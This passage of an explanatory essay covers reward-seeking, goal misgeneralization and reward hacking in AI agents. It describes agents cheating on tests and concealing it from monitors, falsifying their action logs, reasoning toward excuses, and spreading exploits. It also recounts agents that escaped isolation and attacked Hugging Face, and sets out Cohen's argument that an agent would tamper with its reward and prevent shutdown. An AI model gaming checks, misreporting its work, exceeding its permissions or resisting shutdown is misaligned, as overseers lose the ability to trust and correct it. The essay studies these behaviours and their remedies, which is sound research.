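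But an agent that can predict the effects of its actions could work out that pressing the button would bring reward without trying it, much as a person can learn about a drug from a book. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without using a model to plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner accepts this for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans explicitly for reward but needs more computation than any machine could supply. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that such an agent would seek power over its own reward. Turner doubts that real systems will resemble AIXI.

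Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, answers Turner in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines an agent that plays fifty rounds of one unfamiliar video game, then fifty of another, and so on. A liking for coins won't help it in a game without coins. To do well, it has to find out in the first few rounds of each game what raises the score, so it must treat the score as evidence of what it should be doing. Cohen thinks this amounts to seeking reward.

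Turner concedes part of this. If an agent trains on many different tasks, calculations about reward may be strengthened more often than calculations specific to any one task, because all the tasks involve reward. Turner's account is therefore more plausible for a robot that has only ever collected trash, and Cohen's is more plausible for an agent that has to discover the aim of each new task from its score.

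### CoinRun

Turner based his argument on how training works. A year earlier, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) had reported experiments in which agents trained with a correct reward pursued a different goal from the one rewarded. The best-known experiment uses *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0.

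The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

To see why training allowed this, compare the reward the agent received with one that it might have received for reaching the end:

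| What happens | Reward for the coin | Reward for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent reaches the end, where the coin is | 10 | 10 |
| Training: the agent dies or gets stuck on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test: the agent takes a coin in the middle | 10 | 0 |
| Test: the agent passes the coin and reaches the end | 0 | 10 |

The two columns agree on every possible training run. The algorithm uses only the rewards and what the agent saw and did, so both rewards would have produced exactly the same updates, and more training on the same levels could not have helped. The goal the agent acquired depended on what its network learned most easily, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than moving towards a coin.

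An agent can often succeed without having learned the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference was probably due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

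This is **goal misgeneralization**, in which a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although its training reward was correct. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout, and the *CoinRun* agent scored badly on it in the test. It also differs from simple incompetence. To measure that difference, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable a run is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that wandered until it came across a familiar route.

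An agent can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another of their games, the agent uses up a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well by collecting every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The prospector described earlier dug forever because its designer had rewarded the means, but this agent learned to value keys even though its designer rewarded only opening chests.

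In *CoinRun*, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they randomized the coin's position in just 2% of training levels, which gave the two goals different rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere when they were spread over the last fifth of each training level. An agent in a maze experiment needed more variation. It had learned to run to the corner where the cheese always was, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers scattered the cheese over quite a large area. A designer also has to realize that the position might matter before deciding to vary it.

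Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without new rewards. Their program, a commercial product called ACE, used some test levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person shown a picture of each could pick the coin. With that single answer and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that averaged the two candidates. The result covers only one game, where the correct reward was one of the two candidates.

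It is also unclear to what extent "move right" is a goal. Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's actor and critic separately. The critic, which predicts the return, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it on all 114 occasions. It would have stopped at the wall if the actor had favored the same positions as the critic. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent had no single goal stored inside it.

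### The box and the camera

An agent that does seek reward may instead fail by taking control of the process that supplies it. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would do this. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains their argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how well the world is going. A camera reads it and passes it to the agent as its reward.

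Suppose a box displays a number, and a camera reads it to give an agent its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. These have always been equal, so its past rewards fit both explanations. To test them, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. It would receive a reward of 0.4 under the first explanation and 1 under the second. It receives 1, so it learns that it should control what the camera sees. People would object and switch the agent off, which would end its rewards, so it does best to prevent them from switching it off.

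The test is worth making even if the agent doubts it will succeed. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and the test loses the agent 6 units of reward. If the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 1%, the test gains an average of 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004 per remaining step. Ignoring any reward lost in taking control, the expected gain exceeds the loss if the agent has more than 1,500 steps left.

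The argument has six assumptions, and Cohen says that some of them could fail:

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow agent can repeat one familiar task without any |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that does not plan this way |
| It does not start out almost certain that the box is the source | A chess program has a far simpler explanation, that winning brings reward |
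| Testing the explanations is cheap | For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, a test costs too much |
| Its actions are varied enough for it to gain the power to protect its reward | A program that can only move chess pieces has few ways to affect anything else |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | It may be only slightly more capable than the people who want to stop it |

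If all six assumptions hold, the agent uses every resource it can get to make its reward a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that this would leave no energy for people to grow food.

Designers might try to make the third assumption fail. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that if people told it by, say, pressing a button, the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees except when somebody presses the button. That explanation is a little more complicated than the one without the exception, but it fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen thinks it may be possible to make such explanations complicated enough for an agent to disregard them, and he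 would like researchers to try.

The argument also assumes that the agent chooses its actions by predicting its reward, which Turner disputes. A robot that cares about trash has no reason to spend time on the paper test, because the answer would not help it collect trash.

### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) looks for agents that would gain nothing by such interference. It distinguishes two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can change the reward function itself, for example by rewriting the program that computes it or by preventing a user from correcting it. An agent can also give the function false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Cohen's piece of paper is tampering of the second kind. The *CoastRunners*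 boat did neither, since the game counted its points correctly.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent can push a diamond and two rocks into a goal area. Suppose each diamond there is worth +1 and each rock −1, but the agent can step on a tile that changes the value of a rock to +1. An ordinary agent compares plans by the rewards it will receive, but Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that compares them using its current reward function.

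| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Worth under the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Step on the tile, then bring in everything | 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

At time k, an ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t. The alternative is to add up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which keeps the function fixed at its present version, so changing the function no longer makes a plan score higher. Turner expects the trash robot to treat its button this way, but Everitt and colleagues would deliberately build this method of scoring plans into the agent.

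The method can also preserve a mistaken reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the problem, the designer has accidentally rewarded rocks, and the agent receives the correct function if it walks past the user. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a second design, in which the agent plans as though it will always follow its current function. This agent neither seeks nor avoids the user, so it receives the correction on its way and then collects the diamond. The second design lets people correct the agent but guards less well against accidental changes.

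These results need further assumptions, such as that nobody else responds directly to the reward function. If others could read the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate.

An agent can still feed false inputs to a fixed reward function. If it tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens, the function will count the picture as a diamond. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's estimate of what is in the goal area. The agent knows it put the picture there, so its estimate does not include a real diamond and the trick earns no reward. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's internal estimates correctly, and somebody still has to specify a good reward.

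### Reward function design as a field

Steven Byrnes, who criticized Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards, wants researchers to treat reward function design as its own field. Byrnes (2025) asks in *Reward function design* which rewards, if any, would produce capable agents that do not ruthlessly seek power. He expects future agents to plan using their learned values, which approximate the reward but can differ from it in new situations. Many people, for example, avoid an addictive drug because they foresee the addiction, although taking it would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward function. The same ability in an agent is a problem for a designer who relies on the reward to control it, because a penalty comes too late once the agent has changed its reward function.

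More training does not fully solve the problem. Stopping too early may leave the agent with a goal like moving right, while training for long enough fits the agent's values so closely to the reward that they also fit the reward's mistakes. Byrnes calls these under-sculpting and over-sculpting, and offers no neat way to avoid both.

He is especially worried about rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. With such a reward, a designer who means to punish lying punishes only the lies that people catch. Suppose an agent gains 2 from each lie and loses 10 if somebody catches the lie. If people catch 30% of its lies, lying has an average reward of 2 − 3 = −1. If the agent learns to lie so well that people catch only 10%, the average rises to 2 − 1 = +1.

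Byrnes takes human social instincts as evidence that another kind of reward is possible. People can feel bad just from thinking about a friend's suffering, even when the friend is far away and nobody is watching. He proposes that the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when those people are present and does not unlearn this when they are absent. A comparable reward for an AI system would depend partly on what the system was thinking, so it could penalize a plan to deceive before the system carried it out. But the details of the brain mechanism are Byrnes's own hypothesis, and people with these instincts still lie. An agent might also learn to think in ways that the reward function fails to recognize.

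Turner would prefer that researchers study what training builds inside the agent instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximize. Byrnes also distinguishes the reward from the intended motivation, since a reward function is code and the motivation a designer hopes for is usually described in words. He questions why anyone who could write that motivation perfectly as code would need a reward function.

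### Telling the goals apart

The *CoinRun* test distinguishes an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the end of the level, but it would not expose an agent that seeks reward, because that agent will also go for the coin as long as the coin brings reward. To expose it, a researcher has to separate the reward from the task, for instance by adding a switch that gives a reward of 10 and removing the reward for the coin.

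| Situation | Seeks the coin | Seeks the end of the level | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, worth 10 | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin in the middle, worth 10 | Takes the coin | Goes to the end | Takes the coin |
| Coin in the middle, worth 0; switch at the start, worth 10 | Takes the coin | Goes to the end | Presses the switch |

The agent has to know about the new rewards before it chooses. Otherwise, ignoring the switch will show only that it did not know what the switch did. It must also learn this without any update to its policy, because enough practice with the switch would train almost any agent to press it. Langosco and colleagues' agent could not take the test in the last row, because it had no memory and could learn about a new reward only through training. An agent that seeks reward may also leave the switch alone if it expects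 people to respond to a press by cutting off its rewards.

An agent that gives up the reward of 10 to take the worthless coin is not seeking reward, but it may be seeking a feature that coins share with other objects. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

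## Instructions and graded rewards in language-model agents

Nobody can tell a *CoinRun* agent in words to fetch the coin, so its reward is its only specification of the task. A language model that writes software receives both an instruction and, during training, a reward. The user's instruction states the task, and a **grader**, which may be a program, a set of tests or another model, scores the result to produce the reward. Different people often write the instruction and the grader, and the two can conflict. After training, the user can direct the model only through the instruction, but the grader has already shaped the model's behavior.

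Graders score what they can measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) writes that user ratings serve as a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing tests as a proxy for working code.

### Training on checkable answers

Developers train reasoning models such as o1 and R1 partly on problems whose answers a program can check, a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Suppose an instruction asks for a function that counts the days between any two dates, and forbids special cases written for the tests. There are three tests:

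- 1 March to 2 March 2025 should give 1.
- 1 January to 31 January 2025 should give 30.
- 28 February to 1 March 2024 should give 2, because 2024 was a leap year.

The reward is 1 for passing all three and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Does it do what the instruction asks? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the full calendar rules | Yes | 1 |
| Ignores leap years | No | 0 |
| Treats every fourth year as a leap year | No, it goes wrong in 1900 | 1 |
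| Looks up the three expected answers | No, it fails on all other dates | 1 |

The program that fails for the year 1900 and the one that looks up the answers both receive the same reward as the correct program. The first contains an ordinary mistake that the tests miss, while the second breaks an explicit instruction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct, one looks up the answers and six fail. The two passing attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest version of the method, each passing attempt then gets a score of +0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. These scores depend only on the rewards, not on whether the attempt followed the instruction the model was given.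 Training then makes everything in both passing attempts more probable, including the reasoning that came before the code.

Better tests can remove some shortcuts. In an example from *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a model is given plants labelled toxic or safe and has to write a rule that explains the labels. The intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic. A list that labels plant 1 toxic and plant 2 safe also passes a simple check, but it fails once the checker renames the plants. Testing the date function on randomly chosen dates would also expose the stored answers.

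Extra tests don't help when one of them is wrong. If the January test wrongly expects 31, every correct function fails it, and only a program that breaks the instruction can earn the reward. An honest agent has to accept a reward of 0 and report the faulty test.

### When the tests contradict the instruction

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models did coding tasks with a test that contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models followed the specification. The other five cheated to pass the test in 88% of the comparison episodes. The researchers then added one sentence stating whether the test or the specification should take priority. No model cheated in the 280 episodes with that sentence, and in 279 the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

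All seven models could therefore do the job honestly. The five that cheated had treated the tests as the more authoritative statement of the task. In their written reasoning, they called the tests "the source of truth" or treated the prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". That guess has some basis, since a project's tests are sometimes more up to date than its documents. But an unsure agent could have reported the conflict, as nearly all of them did after the clarification.

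*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous instruction, in which GPT-6 Astra was told that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one. Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When given a definition that limited "your own ability" to its own reasoning, the model did not use Stockfish in any of five attempts, and it lost. However, it had never mentioned Stockfish in its final reports on the first 20 games, and it would have had little reason to leave this out if it thought the help was legitimate.

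The United States standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes whether a test is valid from whether a model disobeyed. Validity depends only on the evaluator's intention. If Stockfish chose the moves, the result doesn't measure how well the language model plays chess, regardless of how the model understood the instruction.

Clearer wording does not always work this well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Common methods included searching the internet for published solutions. Instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The strictest version listed forbidden acts and made automatic failure the penalty. Eight models still passed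 some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. The difference may arise partly because the coding agents had an easy honest alternative, reporting a conflict, while an agent that cannot solve a security exercise has no comparable option.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. The British government's AI Security Institute questioned models that had tried to cheat on evaluations. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

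### Why reward can favour breaking a rule

These models had already finished training, so the experiments do not show why they gave the tests so much weight. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation based on incentives. In Baum's scenarios, an agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. Training favours violations if they still earn more reward on average after penalties.

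Suppose success is worth 10 points. An agent that respects the rule succeeds 40% of the time, and one that breaks it succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 20 points. The average rewards are

respecting the rule: 0.4 × 10 = 4

breaking the rule: 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 5

Breaking the rule gains 5 points from extra successes and costs 4 in penalties. The margin is small, and several changes would reverse it:

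| Situation | Respecting the rule | Breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 5 |
| The monitor catches 30% of violations | 4 | 3 |
| The penalty is 30 points | 4 | 3 |
| The agent gets better at honest work and succeeds 60% of the time | 6 | 5 |
| The penalty is 30 points, but the agent learns to evade the monitor 90% of the time | 4 | 6 |

The last row illustrates Baum's main worry that more training can make an agent less safe, as in Byrnes's example of an agent that gets better at lying. Improving the monitor helps, but Baum describes the result as a contest between monitor and agent that people may need to win every time. Very large penalties can also discourage honest work if the monitor makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs and deducts 100 points each time, honest work earns 4 − 5 = −1 on average, and the agent does better by refusing to work.

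An agent trained this way can understand a safety rule and still treat it as an obstacle. Baum contrasts this with treating the rule as evidence of what people intend, as the robot in inverse reward design does with its written reward. For example, a rule against opening a particular file suggests that its owner would also object to copying it. An agent whose only aim is to avoid the penalty will copy the file if the monitor checks only whether anyone opens it.

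The example assumes that the agent tries breaking the rule often enough to discover that doing so earns more reward, and that training then settles on whichever behaviour earns more. Neither is guaranteed. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, which defends a similar argument, concedes that reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible policy in a complicated environment. The example also treats a penalty only as a subtraction from the reward. A model that loses points for one sneaky act might learn to avoid sneaky acts in general, including those nobody would catch. The same essay counters that a model can learn such an aversion only by sometimes breaking rules, and that no monitor will catch it every time, so training will also reward some of its violations. Experiments are needed to find out how a model generalizes from this mixed experience, because the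 incentives alone don't determine it.

A penalty can be too weak even when the agent doesn't evade it. *TAP* (2026) studies requests that are usually harmless but cause damage in about 10% of episodes (the "risky world"). An agent can act at once or check first, and checking almost always prevents the harm. Acting at once takes fewer steps, so it earns more reward in the other 90%. On one set of tasks, untrained agents avoided harm in only 8–21% of risky episodes. Training with GRPO on average reward made the agents check less, because harmful episodes carried only 2–10% of the weight in the training objective.

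Baum applies the same analysis to reasoning. A coding agent that faces a test that contradicts its specification might write that the specification should prevail, or that the tests are the real specification. The second leads to code that passes. The reward depends only on the code, but the update also strengthens the reasoning, so the agent can learn to produce excuses even though they are never rewarded directly.

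*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports such a change. The researchers trained models towards behaviour that conflicted with a constitution, a written statement of principles for the model. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how far the reasoning looked like a justification of a conclusion already reached, and the ratings rose during training on every task. A model that checks such reasoning for misconduct may accept the justification, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The ratings have a similar weakness, since they depend on a model's judgement of whether reasoning is genuine.

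### What a model learns when it learns to cheat

Training on one kind of cheating can encourage other kinds. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm. On new tasks where hacking would do serious harm, they successfully hacked 78% of the time, up from 28% before training. Training on examples with no supervisor present raised the rate of hacks that required evading a supervisor from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned the tasks' format as well as a disposition to hack.

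Researchers disagree about how far learning to hack rewards leads to other misbehavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews earlier work in which some models that had learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated ways, but others did not, and results varied between runs. The paper's own models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without first seeing documents that mentioned the hacks, and did not become severely misaligned. It is still unclear which features of training cause the wider misbehavior.

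Turner's distinction between collecting reward and seeking it also matters here, because a model that seeks high grades will look for new exploits when the old ones disappear. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for this that uses made-up documents to teach a model what its grader favours and what another authority, such as a user or the law, favours, and then checks which of the two the model tries to satisfy. Repeating the test from versions of the model saved at different points in training shows whether training on checkable answers moves the model towards the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had reported. This was one person's project for a training course, but it suggests that training on checkable answers doesn't make every model seek high grades.

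### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so an agent can pick up an exploit without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could instead submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

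| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, in the first round of teamwork | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% to a sentence that only the teams received, stating that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams without it. The sentence described the grader and did not lift the ban, but it led many agents to break the rule in order to pass the tests.

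A teammate's accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents copied an identical cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted", and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. But most agents still copied the cheat, and the label can't explain why so many copied one that the system had rejected. They had watched correct code fail, and the cheat was the only working code they could see.

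The effect partly carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, so most of the effect was lost without the earlier conversation.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In small teams, a warning worked well if it came before any approval. When it came after an approval, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when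 the same cheat had no label.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem contained a test that penalized honest work.

Google DeepMind saw an exploit spread in a similar way when it set a group of 100 Gemini agents to work on proving 71 mathematical conjectures, as The Next Web reports in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the grader that the company had not planted, and 27 minutes later the exploit had spread through the agents' shared library to the whole set of problems. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

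### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case of agents working against a grader took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran large numbers of agents on a benchmark of cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves the break-in succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators, whom OpenAI allowed to read the agents' messages and reasoning, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

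Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in, so they could not pass honestly, as with Vaid's faulty tests. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags without doing the exercises. METR understands that submitting these flags would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.

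The attack grew out of this work. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all on a small scale.

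This behaviour resembles that of Cohen's imaginary agent, which holds a piece of paper in front of the camera to find out where its reward comes from. Some agents risked failing their own exercises by running experiments to gather information for the group. An agent interested only in its own score would have had little reason to do that, so reward-seeking in the strict sense does not explain everything they did. They may have acquired a broader goal of getting exercises marked as passed, whoever submitted them.

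METR's account of the motive depends on what the agents wrote, which may leave out the real causes of their behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Baum presents the incident as a consequence of training that focuses on reward. The investigation's findings fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or compare models trained in different ways.

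### Correcting the reward or changing what the model learns

Developers can try to make the reward match the instruction more closely by repairing faulty tests, adding hidden ones, or giving a grading model a list of written criteria. For the date function, the grader might check whether the code handles leap years, whether it contains stored answers, and whether the agent reported any problem with the tests. Such a grader can reward honesty, which a pass mark alone does not measure.

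Models can be good at this kind of grading. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous hacks, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. A grader that works on finished models may still fail during training, when the model has many chances to find the grader's weaknesses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite cases in which models learned hacks too subtle for the judge to detect, or impersonated the judge.

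Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when penalties remove cheating and when they teach a model to conceal it. Let v be the reward for a successful cheat, d the chance of detection, and p the probability that a detected cheat loses its reward. Then

average reward for cheating = v × (1 − p × d) − costs

Suppose a finished task is worth 1, minus the effort it takes. Honest work takes 0.2, cheating takes 0.1, and concealing the cheating takes another 0.1. The monitor detects 80% of open cheats and 10% of concealed ones.

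| Policy of the developer | Honest work | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Detected cheats lose their reward | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cheating never earns anything | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The penalty makes honest work the best choice on tasks the agent can solve. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so the best choice is concealed cheating. Repairing the test so that no cheat can pass removes the incentive to cheat in both cases, but the developer can only repair it against cheats they know about.

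Hochberg also considers rewarding honest reports of failure. In this example, a report would have to earn at least 0.7 to compete with concealed cheating, nearly as much as finishing the task. If honest work reduced the agent's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.2, the agent would net only 0.6 and could do better by reporting failure on tasks it was able to solve.

Other remedies leave the reward unchanged but change what the model learns from it. In Hu and colleagues' method, GRAFT, a monitor flags suspected hacks but does not penalize them. The training algorithm confines the updates from flagged attempts to an extra set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. Detection does not lower the model's reward, so the model gains nothing in training by evading the monitor. Deleting the parameters can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed, presumably because these relied on the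 same parameters as the hacks it caught. So far, Hu and colleagues have tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

Developers can also train a model on reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people advice on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that training on explanations carries over to new situations better than training on similar cases. Baum doubts that such training is sufficient, because an agent that can tell alignment training from task training may learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Fictional dilemmas do not test that possibility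 very well, since they look much more like ethics training than like a graded coding task.

The newest models cheat less on at least one independent test. The safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents from 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from those two companies had the seven lowest rates, and also gives the rate for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

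| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in one and never in the rest would score 4%, so the gap between the two OpenAI models is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for one scenario to explain. The tracker does not show whether the developers achieved their low rates by repairing their graders or by changing what their models learned from those graders.

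A low rate on one test also may not hold on others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Hu and colleagues note that Anthropic documented some reward hacking by the model. Gray Swan keeps its 25 scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to behave well only on them.
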